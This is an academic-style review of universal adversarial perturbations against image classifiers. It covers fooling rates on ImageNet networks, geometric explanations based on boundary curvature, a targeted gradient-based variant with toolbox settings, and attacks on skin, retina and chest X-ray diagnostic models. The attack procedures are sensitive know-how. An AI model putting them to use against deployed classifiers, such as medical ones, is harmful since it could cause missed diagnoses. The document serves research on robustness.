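Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the procedure on six ImageNet networks, with the 10,000 crafting images and the budgets already described (2,000 for L2 and 10 for L∞). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report these fooling rates in the published version:

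| Network | L2, crafting set | L2, validation | L∞, crafting set | L∞, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The perturbations fool the classifiers almost as often on the 50,000 validation images as on the 10,000 images used to build them. The largest gap is 2.4 percentage points, for VGG-19 under the L2 norm, and for CaffeNet the fooling rate is slightly higher on the validation images under both norms. So the perturbations do not seriously overfit, even though each has about 150,000 adjustable values.

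The ranking of the networks by vulnerability depends on the norm. CaffeNet and VGG-F are the easiest to fool under L∞ but rank in the middle under L2. VGG-16 has the highest fooling rate under L2 and nearly the lowest under L∞. The L∞ budget permits perturbations with almost twice the L2 norm that the L2 budget allows, yet the four deeper networks have fooling rates 3 to 12 percentage points lower under L∞. The mismatch between L2 steps and L∞ clipping, which the paper does not examine, may be part of the reason.

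The rates are also a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. The loop stops when it reaches its target fooling rate on X, and the paper doesn't report the δ or the number of passes used for the table. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists later white-box methods that fool VGG-16 on up to 97.4% of images, compared with 78.3% here. (The survey lists the CaffeNet rate of 93.3% under AlexNet, a closely related network.) Sampling error on 50,000 images is only about 0.2 percentage points, but the paper reports just one rate per network and norm, so it doesn't show how much the rate varies from run to run.

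These fooling rates don't measure lost accuracy, because they include images the classifier had already misclassified. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) measured an accuracy of 57.75% for AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet images. If CaffeNet is about as accurate, it had already misclassified a good share of the images counted in its 93.3% fooling rate.

### Fewer images, and many different solutions

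Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the GoogLeNet experiment with crafting sets of 500 to 4,000 images. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, the perturbation still fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation images. This is well above the rate for random noise but less than half the rate with 10,000 crafting images. The size of the crafting set also matters for small images, since the procedure needs at least 2,000 of them for LeNet on CIFAR-10, according to the follow-up analysis.

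The need for so many images is partly due to the DeepFool-based procedure itself. Zhang and colleagues' survey cites a method by Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) that computes universal perturbations from the derivatives of a network's hidden layers. With only 64 images, it reaches a fooling rate of more than 60% on the ImageNet validation set. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still used the two set sizes from 2017, testing their own method with 10,000 and 500 crafting images.

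The perturbation depends on the order of the images, so reshuffling X gives a different one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet this way. The five patterns look alike, but the cosine between any two was at most 0.1, an angle of at least 84 degrees. This is possible because a texture shifted by a few pixels looks the same but can be nearly perpendicular to the original. A small cosine is unremarkable, since two random vectors with 150,528 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.003. The experiment shows that a network has many universal perturbations, so a defender who blocks one still has to deal with the others.

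### Same size, other directions

To find out what makes these patterns effective, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared one with five other patterns on CaffeNet, scaled to the same L2 norm:

- a random vector
- DeepFool's perturbation for one randomly chosen image
- the fast gradient sign perturbation for one such image
- the sum of the single-image perturbations over all of X
- the average ImageNet image

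At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled 85% of the validation images and random vectors fooled 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported on a conference poster that the five alternatives fooled between 2% and 45% of images, so the best of them fooled just over half as many as the universal perturbation.

The fourth pattern is the most informative comparison because it also adds up DeepFool steps, but computes each one from a clean image without regard to the other images. In the linear example, the steps for points on opposite sides of the boundary would cancel, and the sum would keep adding length for images that are already across. The outer loop instead checks each image and starts from xᵢ + v. It fools at least 40 percentage points more of the images, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the loop's feedback and not from the DeepFool steps alone.

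Random vectors are weak for the same reason as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit, where random noise is less effective by a factor of about √d, with d the number of pixel values. To reach a flat nearest boundary at distance ‖r‖, random noise must have a length of about √d‖r‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times the length allowed for a universal perturbation. They argue that if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise. Because universal perturbations are much shorter, the orientations must be related.

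### Shared boundary directions

The shortest perturbation r(x) that changes the label of an image x is perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, so its direction shows how the boundary is oriented near x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for the validation images, scaled each vector to length 1 and used the results as the columns of a matrix N. They computed N's singular values, which measure how strongly the columns concentrate along a few perpendicular directions. A linear two-class classifier gives only one nonzero singular value because all the columns are parallel, while columns drawn at random give singular values that fall off slowly.

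The singular values for CaffeNet's boundary normals fall off quickly, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. Such a subspace would explain why steps computed for some images also move others across a boundary, and why a few hundred crafting images can be enough to find useful directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the idea on images they had not used to compute the subspace. They took the 100 leading directions, out of about 150,000, and drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace they span. It fooled nearly 38% of the images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. This supports the explanation, because the vector was random apart from lying in the subspace.

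A random direction in the subspace has a fooling rate 47 points below the universal perturbation's 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to the loop, which picks an especially good direction in the subspace. That is plausible, but they do not report how much of the universal perturbation lies in the subspace, so the loop could equally be using directions outside it. The normals may also be imprecise, because they rely on DeepFool to approximate the shortest perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later found that DeepFool's perturbations were far from perpendicular to the boundary on a ResNet-18, though close to perpendicular on LeNet. The shallow CaffeNet is closer in design to LeNet than to ResNet-18.

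The follow-up analysis turned the explanation into a theorem. Suppose the boundary near every image is flat and at distance 1, and all the normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a vector v of length √(em)/δ, with e ≈ 2.718, such that for at least a share 1 − δ of images, adding or subtracting v changes the label. This length grows with √m, whereas the length needed with random noise grows with √d. A linear classifier with K classes has normals of the form wᵢ − wⱼ, which span at most K − 1 dimensions, so in that case m is small compared with d.

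This result does not fully explain the ImageNet rates. For m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives a length of about 82, while the L2 budget is only about fifteen times the average distance DeepFool covers on CaffeNet. The theorem also lets the attacker choose between v and −v for each image, which a universal perturbation does not allow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normals of deep networks usually span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound even looser. They conclude that flat boundaries are not a sufficient explanation.

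### Curved boundaries

Their second explanation adds curvature. Consider the plane that contains the image x, its nearest boundary point at distance a, and a direction v parallel to the boundary at that point. If the boundary is flat, moving x along v never reaches it. If the boundary bends around x like a circle of radius R, moving along v reaches it after a distance of

√(2aR − a²)

For a = 1 and R = 10 this distance is about 4.4, and −v reaches the boundary after the same distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call such a boundary positively curved. A negatively curved boundary bends away from the image and is harder to reach than a flat one. Curvature alone does not lift the limit for two classes, because a stretch of boundary that bends around the images on one side bends away from those on the other.

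Their theorem for this case assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, the boundary is positively curved along most directions. If κ measures the curvature, with larger values for tighter bends, and the nearest boundary is again at distance 1, then a universal perturbation exists with a norm of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ. According to the proof, random vectors from this subspace should be universal perturbations, which gives a way to construct them.

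They tried the method on LeNet with CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they computed the matrix of second derivatives describing the boundary's curvature nearby, then averaged the matrices and kept the leading directions of the average. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was indeed positively curved on average along random directions in this subspace, provided that m was small. Random vectors from the subspace fooled nearly 85% of the validation images, at a fifth of the norm needed for random noise to fool most images. The original procedure did about as well but used twenty times as many images to craft its perturbation. Random vectors from the subspace of normals in the earlier explanation could not reach such rates.

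This is much stronger evidence than the 38% test because it reproduces the full effect without running the loop, but it comes from a small network with ten classes. For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show cross-sections of CaffeNet's decision boundary, which bends strongly towards the image along the universal perturbation and is nearly flat along random directions. The loop has no rule that favours curved directions, so this curvature is a real finding about its output. The cross-sections don't show how much of the 85% fooling rate on CaffeNet is due to it.

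Newer measurements partly support this account. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, computed the full set of curvatures at boundary points near 50 test images, for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They found positive and negative curvatures at every point, and for normally trained networks the average curvature near an image tended to be negative. This rules out a simpler reading in which boundaries are positively curved in general and wrap around their images, but the 2017 theorem needs only a small subspace of positive curvature. Paiton and colleagues also found much stronger curvature along directions in which the boundary is close than along random ones. They did not test whether different images share their positively curved directions, which is the assumption that matters most for universal perturbations. They say their method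 corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates, and they list the follow-up analysis among the works they improve on.

### Dominant classes

To show which classes the fooled images are assigned to, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of GoogLeNet's classes, with an arrow from class i to class j if the universal perturbation makes the network classify most images of class i as j. The graph has several separate groups, and within each group nearly all the arrows point to a single class, which they called a dominant label. The loop produces these labels without being given a target class, because DeepFool moves each image toward the nearest decision boundary.

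One group in the paper's illustration consists mostly of household objects, such as a wardrobe, a refrigerator, a pillow and a window shade. Another includes the great grey owl, the platypus, the leopard, the digital clock, the slide rule and the space shuttle. Resemblance between objects may explain the first group but hardly the second. In the paper's twelve example pictures for GoogLeNet, macaw, African grey and Indian elephant each appear twice as the new label, which would be very unlikely if the new labels were spread evenly over 1,000 classes.

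Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that dominant classes occupy large regions of image space, so a perturbation is likely to push an image into one. They do not test this or report what share of images ends up in each dominant class. The loop may also reinforce its early steps. Once v moves images towards a class, the next image xᵢ + v starts closer to that class, so DeepFool is more likely to step towards it again. The paper's experiments cannot separate this effect from that of region size.

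Jetley and colleagues connect dominant classes with curvature. For each class c, they used a targeted form of DeepFool to bring images of other classes to c's boundary, and averaged the second derivatives there to find the most curved directions. Moving images either way along a positively curved direction raised c's score until it exceeded all the others. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern made a Network in Network trained on CIFAR-10 classify a deer and other images as frogs. When they plotted the frog score against the strength of the pattern, the curves for different images had almost the same shape and differed mainly in height. Moving images along negatively curved directions pushed them out of the class, and moving them along flat directions had no visible effect.

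They then kept only the images' components along a small number of strongly curved directions. In many cases the networks classified these reduced images almost as accurately as the originals. So the directions along which a network is easiest to fool are also the ones it uses to recognise objects, and suppressing them as a defence reduces accuracy. For ImageNet networks, Jetley and colleagues used the leading singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations instead of computing curvature, and saw the same relation with accuracy. These vectors are similar to the ones from which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had drawn the 38% perturbation.

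On this account, a universal perturbation strongly expresses the pattern the network associates with a class, and that class becomes dominant. This fits the arrows in the GoogLeNet graph better than shared normals alone, which do not imply that perturbed images will end up in the same class. It does not explain why only some classes become dominant, since Jetley and colleagues found directions associated with every class they examined.

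### Perturbations as features

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, reach a similar view without referring to boundaries. They feed the network the image, the perturbation and their sum separately, and record the scores for all classes. They then correlate the scores for the sum with the scores for each part. The part with the higher correlation contributes more to the network's response.

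They checked the measure on VGG-19 by adding together 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet images. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two images, and in 96% of these, that image's scores had the higher correlation with the scores for the sum. When they added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" to an image, the scores for the sum followed those for the perturbation, and their correlation with the image's scores was close to zero. The image had about as little influence as random noise normally has when added to an image. By contrast, perturbations computed for a single image had little effect on the scores by themselves and worked only in combination with that image.

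Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that images act as noise on top of them. They agree with Jetley and colleagues about what the perturbations do but disagree about the cause. Jetley and colleagues attribute the effect to strongly curved directions, while Zhang and colleagues think curvature isn't needed to explain it.

Their evidence applies less directly to the DeepFool-based procedure than to targeted attacks. They trained their perturbations by minimising a loss function instead of adding up DeepFool steps, and their main analysis uses one randomly chosen image. An untargeted perturbation, the kind Algorithm 1 produces, still affected the scores more than the image did, but by a smaller margin than in the sea lion case.

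## Replacing DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, and targeted attacks

In the DeepFool-based procedure, the inner step only has to find a small change that moves xᵢ + v across a decision boundary, and any attack on a single image can supply that change. An attacker can therefore compute each addition to v with the fast gradient sign method instead of DeepFool, while keeping the loop over the crafting set, the running sum v and the projection. Each run uses only one of the two attacks.

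Hirano and Takemoto replaced DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method because the original procedure cannot target a chosen class. With the sign method, the attacker must also choose a step length ε and, for a targeted attack, a class t.

### The inner step as a setting

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source Python library of attacks and defences, written mainly at IBM Research. Its version of the universal attack lets the user choose the single-image attack, as well as the crafting set and the budget. If the user chooses the untargeted fast gradient sign method, each step increases the loss for the label C(x) that the network gives the image.

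Their version also checks each inner step and discards it if the label has not changed. DeepFool almost always passes this check because it continues until the label changes, but a sign step of fixed length can easily fail. The check as printed tests the image plus the new step and leaves out v, which is probably a misprint. In the linear example of the previous section, DeepFool moved the point at distance 4 by only 2, because v had already moved it the other 2. If the check left out v, that step would fail, and so would most later steps in any run.

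The current documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lets the user choose the inner attack by name. For the untargeted universal attack, the default is DeepFool, and the eleven alternatives include the fast gradient sign method. The documentation lists the targeted universal attack separately and credits it to Hirano and Takemoto. Its default is the fast gradient sign method, and the only alternative is SimBA, a black-box attack. DeepFool is not an option for the targeted attack because the toolbox has only the untargeted version of DeepFool.

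Supplying labels also affects the result. Nicolae and colleagues advise against giving correct labels to an untargeted attack, which otherwise uses the network's own predictions. Trusted-AI's release notes for a later version, *ART 1.3.2*, list a change that makes the universal attack pass any correct labels the user provides to the inner attack. If the network already misclassifies an image, the inner attack then pushes the image away from a label the network did not predict, and the prediction may well stay the same. Leaving the labels out is therefore better for a high fooling rate.

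### The targeted algorithm

The attacker supplies the crafting set X, the target class t, the norm, the budget ξ, the step length ε and a maximum number of passes. Hirano and Takemoto then proceed as follows:

1. Set v = 0.
2. Take the next image x from X, in random order. If C(x + v) = t, skip it.
3. Otherwise, compute one targeted gradient step s at the point x + v.
4. If C(x + v + s) = t, replace v with the projection of v + s. If not, leave v as it is.
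5. After the last image, measure the targeted success rate on X. Stop if it is 100% or if this was the last permitted pass. Otherwise, start another pass.

For an L∞ budget, s is the usual targeted sign step, −ε · sign(∇J(x + v, t)). For an L2 budget it is

s = −ε · ∇J(x + v, t) / ‖∇J(x + v, t)‖₂

Nicolae and colleagues print the L2 formula without the minus sign, although their text describes a step that lowers the loss. The formula as printed would move images away from t. Hirano and Takemoto call their inner step the fast gradient sign method, but all their experiments use the L2 norm, so no step in their published results takes the sign of a gradient.

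Step 2 compares the label with t, whereas the untargeted loop compares it with C(x), so images that the network already assigns to t never contribute. With two classes and a linear score, the targeted loop skips the points on the target's side, and all remaining steps point in the same direction. This removes the conflict between points on opposite sides of the boundary that stalled the DeepFool-based loop.

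With more classes, the steps from different images still have a part in common. Take a linear score w_k·x + b_k for each class k, let p_k be the probability the network gives class k, and use the usual loss J(x, t) = −log p_t. Then

−∇J(x, t) = w_t − Σ p_k w_k

The term w_t is the same for every image, so it builds up in the sum. The subtracted term is an average of the class weights and depends on which classes the network currently assigns high probability to. In a deep network, gradients that vary from image to image replace the weights, so the shared part is smaller. Such a shared part would fit Hirano and Takemoto's observation that their perturbations seem to show the shapes of objects in the target class.

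The formula also shows that replacing DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method changes little under the L2 norm. If the network is almost certain that x belongs to class c, the subtracted average is close to w_c and the step points along w_t − w_c. A targeted version of DeepFool would step in the same direction, so the two inner steps differ only in length, as in the two-class example.

### The acceptance test

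Step 4 accepts a gradient step only if it moves the image into the target class. A single gradient step is not guaranteed to do this, and without the test the loop would use part of its budget on steps that bring no image into the target class. As a result, images far from the target class have no influence on v until other images have moved v towards that class.

The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 shows the effect. The target is the negative class, ε = 1 under the L∞ norm, and the budget is large enough that it never limits the perturbation. Every step is (−1, −1), which lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7. The crafting set has three points, (3, 4), (2, 1) and (1, 3), with scores of 20, 5 and 10.

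| Pass | Point | Score at x | Score at x + v | Score after the step | Accepted | v afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 20 | 20 | 13 | no | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | −2 | yes | (−1, −1) |
| 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 3 | −4 | yes | (−2, −2) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 20 | 6 | −1 | yes | (−3, −3) |

The point scoring 20 adds nothing to v in the first pass, because one step lowers its score only to 13. The point scoring 5 crosses the boundary in one step. That step also brings the point scoring 10 close enough to cross with one more step, and the two steps together do the same for the point scoring 20. The final v lowers every score by 21 and puts all three points in the target class.

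The order of the images affects the number of passes. The loop finishes in one pass if it visits the points from the lowest score to the highest, but takes three in the reverse order, because each pass then accepts only one step.

If the crafting set lacks the point scoring 5, the loop makes no progress. One step only lowers the other two scores to 3 and 13, so the loop rejects both steps. Since v is still zero, the next pass computes the same steps and rejects them again. A step length of ε = 2 would fix this, because it lowers the score by 14 and moves the point scoring 10 across the boundary. DeepFool can't stall this way on a linear classifier, because it always covers the full distance to the boundary.

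The test also comes before the projection, so an accepted step does not always convert the image that produced it. Suppose ξ = 2 in the example. In the fourth row, v + s = (−3, −3) passes the test, but the projection then cuts it back to (−2, −2), and the point returns to a score of 6. The same happens in every later pass.

Hirano and Takemoto use a single fixed ε, but Nicolae and colleagues describe a variant of the sign method that would avoid the initial stall. It increases the step from ε to 2ε, 3ε and so on until the attack succeeds or the step reaches a preset maximum. If a targeted version were used as the inner step, the point scoring 20 would contribute (−3, −3) on its first visit.

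### Step length, cost and the published code

In their ImageNet experiments, Hirano and Takemoto set ε to 0.5 and the budget ξ to 3,000 or 4,000. If ε and ξ both refer to pixel values from 0 to 255, the loop needs at least 6,000 accepted steps to use up the smaller budget, and more if the steps do not all point the same way. It can take at most 200,000 steps, one per image in each of five passes over 40,000 images.

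A step of 0.5 is very short compared with DeepFool's average perturbations on GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, which correspond to norms of about 95 and 135 for a typical ImageNet image. The target class is usually even further away, since DeepFool moves an image to the nearest class. While v is zero, an image can pass the acceptance test only if it lies almost exactly on the target class's boundary, and even a set of 40,000 may include very few such images. The published success rates show that v did grow, but the paper does not report how many steps the loop accepted or how it came to accept the first ones.

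Neither the paper nor the toolbox's documentation settles whether the experiments applied the test exactly as the pseudocode has it. That question takes a reading of the source code, which Hirano and Takemoto released for the CIFAR-10 experiments. The toolbox has included the method since version 1.4, according to the Hirano and Takemoto journal article of 2020. Its documentation does not mention an acceptance test. It does show that the default settings differ from those in the paper:

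| | CIFAR-10 experiment | ImageNet experiment | Toolbox default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | L2 | L2 | L∞ |
| Budget ξ | varied | 3,000 and 4,000 | 10 |
| Maximum number of passes | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Success rate that ends the run | 100% | 100% | above 80% |

The last row matters most when comparing results. A run with the default settings stops once it succeeds on more than 80% of the crafting set, so a published rate slightly above 80% may reflect this setting rather than the limit of the attack. The default budget assumes pixel values from 0 to 255. If the software has rescaled them to between 0 and 1, a limit of 10 has no effect, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. The user also has to match the inner step's separate ε to the pixel scale.

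Replacing DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method clearly reduces computation. The whole ImageNet run takes at most 200,000 gradients with the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool could take 230,000 for one pass over just 10,000 images, at the 23 gradients per image that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted on a ResNet-50. It is unknown whether the replacement also weakens the attack, since Hirano and Takemoto did not run the same targeted loop with both inner steps.

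Hirano and Takemoto's own argument about computation concerns a different method, from *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017), which trains a second neural network to produce universal perturbations. They write in the journal version that this method requires too much computation for large images such as those in ImageNet. But they took their three ImageNet target classes from that study, and in the preprint they had left a comparison of computational requirements to future work.

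### Targeted success on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Hirano and Takemoto attacked a VGG-20 and a ResNet-20, which classify 91.1% and 91.3% of the test images correctly. They built the perturbations from 10,000 training images, 1,000 per class, and measured success on all 10,000 test images. They targeted each of the ten classes in turn, with ε set to 0.006, and allowed up to ten passes over the training images.

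This ε must refer to rescaled pixel values. If it were on the 0–255 scale, ten passes over 10,000 images could produce a perturbation with a norm of at most 600, or 8% of the average image's norm, but the experiments include perturbations above 10%.

The targeted success rate rose steeply as the relative size of the perturbation increased from 2% to 6%. It exceeded 80% at a size of 5% and was close to 100% at sizes above 10%. Random vectors of the same size had far lower success rates. Results were similar for both networks, and almost the same for crafting and test images. The baseline is about 10%, so a success rate of 80% means that the perturbation moved roughly 70% of all images into the target class.

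A perturbation with a relative size of 5% changes each pixel value by about 7 levels when spread evenly, and one of 10% by about 13. Hirano and Takemoto describe the 5% perturbations as almost imperceptible, based on example pictures. The near-perfect rates require a relative size of at least 10%.

### Targeted success on ImageNet

On ImageNet, they attacked VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, using 40,000 images to craft the perturbations and 10,000 to test them. The target classes were golf ball, broccoli and stone wall. The perturbations had relative L2 sizes of 6% and 8%, compared with the usual 4% for untargeted perturbations. The table gives the targeted success rates on the test images.

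| Target class | VGG-16, 6% | VGG-19, 6% | ResNet-50, 6% | VGG-16, 8% | VGG-19, 8% | ResNet-50, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6% | 55.2% | 66.5% | 80.6% | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| Broccoli | 29.0% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 73.9% |
| Stone wall | 46.7% | 48.1% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 72.9% | 91.3% |

Random vectors of the same size reached less than 1% in every case, and the baseline with 1,000 equally common classes is about 0.1%, so almost all of the success is due to the direction of the perturbation. The rates on the images used to make the perturbations are at most 1.2 percentage points higher, and in one case slightly lower. The Hirano and Takemoto journal version takes this as a sign that the perturbations did not overfit, which is reasonable because each was made from 40,000 images.

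The targeted attack is much harder than the untargeted one. At a norm of 2,000, the DeepFool-based procedure changed the labels of 90.3% of images on VGG-16. Even at a larger norm of 3,000, the targeted perturbations made the same type of network assign only 29.0% to 57.6% of images to the chosen class. A larger budget helps most where success is lowest. Raising the budget from 6% to 8% roughly doubled the success rate for broccoli on VGG-16, while the rate for stone wall on ResNet-50 rose by 17 points.

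The larger perturbations are also easier to see. A perturbation with a norm of 4,000 would change every pixel value by about 10 levels if spread evenly, so some values must change by more than the usual L∞ budget allows. Hirano and Takemoto found the perturbations partly visible on whitish images, such as a photograph of a trimaran.

### Why the rates differ

Hirano and Takemoto note that success depends on the target class and on the network, but they do not explain either difference. In the table, the order of difficulty varies by network. Golf ball is the easiest target on both VGG networks, while stone wall is the easiest on ResNet-50. Broccoli is the hardest on all three. ResNet-50 has the highest success rates although it is the most accurate of the three, with a test accuracy of 74.6%. The experiment included no other residual network, so we can't tell from it whether residual networks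 in general are easier to attack in this way.

They offer two explanations for the lower rates on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. One is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the target class has to score higher than 999 others instead of nine. That is plausible, and ImageNet's larger images should, if anything, raise the rates, because in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit the same change per pixel value has more effect on a larger image. But the two experiments also differ in the networks, the number of passes and the step length, so they do not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

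The other explanation is that they crafted the perturbations on ImageNet validation images, and the network's own training images might have given higher rates. Later evidence makes this less likely. In their 2020 paper on perturbations as features, Zhang and colleagues crafted targeted universal perturbations from proxy images, taken from a different dataset, and achieved success rates comparable to those of methods that use the original training data. Their procedure minimises a loss function and has no acceptance test, so the result may not fully apply here.

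The five-pass limit is another possible cause. The loop stops early only if the success rate reaches 100%, which didn't happen in any of the ImageNet runs, so they all ended at the limit. Hirano and Takemoto do not report whether the success rate was still rising after the fifth pass. An experiment with more passes or a larger ε would show how much of the gap comes from the settings.

Three targets are also a small sample of 1,000 classes. Hayes and Danezis picked them at random, so they did not deliberately choose easy ones, but the rates for the three still differ by up to 29 points on the same network and at the same perturbation size. A random draw of three classes has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of including none from the hardest tenth, so the attack may well do much worse for some classes than for broccoli. The CIFAR-10 results do not have this limitation because all ten classes served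 as targets.

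## Skin, retina and chest image classifiers

Many medical image classifiers choose among only a few diagnoses, so a universal perturbation has fewer wrong classes to push images into than it does on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In 2021, Hirano and colleagues tested the untargeted and targeted versions of the loop with fast-gradient-sign steps on three such tasks.

### Three tasks and seven networks

- **Skin:** photographs of lesions in seven classes, with 7,000 images for training and 3,015 for testing. Two thirds of the test images show a melanocytic naevus, an ordinary mole. Melanoma, the most dangerous class, accounts for one in nine.
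- **Retina:** cross-sectional scans from optical coherence tomography, in four classes. One class is the normal retina. The others are choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal blood vessels under the retina), diabetic macular oedema (a build-up of fluid) and drusen (deposits typical of early macular degeneration). There are 7,840 training and 3,360 test images, with equal numbers per class.
- **Chest:** X-rays with or without pneumonia, half of each, with 1,800 for training and 540 for testing.

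Hirano and colleagues built their classifiers by transfer learning, which is common in medical imaging because labelled images are scarce. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer with one output per diagnosis, and trained all the weights for 50 epochs on the medical images. They did this with seven architectures, including Inception ResNet V2, which adds ResNet's shortcuts to Inception's blocks. The average test accuracy was 87.3% for skin, 95.8% for retina and 98.4% for chest.

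They computed the perturbations from each task's training images in up to 15 passes. The relative size was 4% for skin and chest and 6% for retina, where a fooling rate of about 70% required a larger perturbation. In L∞, these sizes allow each pixel value to change by 9 to 10 levels for skin and chest and about 15 for retina. In L2, the limit for retina is a norm of about 905, the smallest of the three despite the higher percentage, because the retinal scans are so dark.

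### Untargeted rates

The table gives the fooling rates on the test images in per cent. The numbers in brackets are the random controls.

| Network | Skin, L2 | Retina, L2 | Chest, L2 | Skin, L∞ | Retina, L∞ | Chest, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 92.2 (14.1) | 70.2 (1.0) | 81.7 (2.4) | 90.0 (11.8) | 73.9 (3.4) | 79.8 (3.0) |
| VGG-16 | 87.6 (4.9) | 72.4 (0.2) | 49.8 (2.2) | 86.4 (3.5) | 74.9 (1.8) | 50.0 (2.2) |
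| VGG-19 | 89.2 (5.2) | 72.8 (0.4) | 49.3 (3.9) | 87.0 (3.7) | 74.7 (2.1) | 49.3 (4.4) |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 (11.6) | 71.2 (1.1) | 72.6 (7.2) | 87.9 (10.1) | 74.8 (5.4) | 73.0 (7.4) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 94.5 (16.7) | 69.6 (1.4) | 78.0 (2.6) | 90.3 (15.2) | 74.0 (3.2) | 77.0 (3.3) |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8 (12.0) | 68.8 (1.3) | 69.8 (3.9) | 82.9 (10.2) | 73.0 (3.6) | 71.7 (4.1) |
| DenseNet-169 | 93.8 (11.7) | 50.3 (1.3) | 67.6 (2.8) | 84.2 (9.1) | 72.3 (4.0) | 71.3 (3.7) |

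Every universal perturbation fools the classifier more often than its random control, by about 45 percentage points or more, so the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the results. Random noise changes labels most often on skin images, up to 16.7% of the time, which suggests that many of these images lie close to a decision boundary.

Skin classifiers appear the most vulnerable and the two VGG networks appear fairly robust on chest X-rays, largely because of the number of classes and how common each one is.

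### The highest rate that one class allows

Suppose a perturbation sends every image to the same class k, and let q_k be the share of images that the network assigns to k before the attack. Those images keep their label and all the others change it, so

fooling rate = 1 − q_k

If a perturbation makes the network assign every image to one class, and the network's original predictions were spread evenly over K classes, the fooling rate is 1 − 1/K. That gives 50% for two classes, 75% for four, 90% for ten and 99.9% for 1,000. A perturbation can exceed this rate only if it also moves images out of that class. This calculation follows from the definition of the fooling rate and is not in Hirano and colleagues' paper.

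The retinal classes are equally common and the networks are accurate, so a perturbation that sends every scan to one class has a fooling rate close to 75%. All seven L∞ results lie between 72.3% and 74.9%. Six of the seven L2 results lie between 68.8% and 72.8%, and the result for DenseNet-169 is well below that range. The L∞ budget for retinal scans permits perturbations with at least five times the L2 norm allowed by the L2 budget, but it raises the fooling rate for those six networks by only about two to four percentage points. This would be expected if the smaller perturbation already sends nearly every scan to one class. Hirano and colleagues found such dominant classes, with Inception V3 assigning most perturbed scans to neovascularisation and ResNet-50 assigning most to macular oedema.

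On chest X-rays, fooling rates for the VGG networks are within one percentage point of the 50% maximum. VGG-16 classified most images as pneumonia under the L2 perturbation (49.8% fooling rate) and as normal under the L∞ perturbation (50.0%). The rates are nearly equal, but the first perturbation causes false alarms in healthy people and the second causes missed cases of pneumonia.

The other five networks have fooling rates of 67.6% to 81.7% on chest X-rays, too high to result from a single dominant class. Inception V3 mostly swapped the two classes, labelling normal X-rays as pneumonia and pneumonia X-rays as normal. When the two predictions are equally common, a fooling rate of 81.7% means that at least 63% of the images in each class changed label. A linear two-class classifier cannot swap classes this way, so these networks must respond to the same pattern differently depending on the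 image, at least at this perturbation size.

The skin dataset is unbalanced, so its ceiling depends heavily on which class dominates. The estimates below use the test images' correct labels in place of the networks' predictions. They could be several percentage points off, since the networks' average accuracy is 87.3%.

| Class receiving every image | Test images | Share | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
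| Melanocytic naevus | 2,016 | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Melanoma | 335 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Benign keratosis | 335 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 144 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Actinic keratosis | 98 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Vascular lesion | 48 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Dermatofibroma | 39 | 1.3% | 98.7% |

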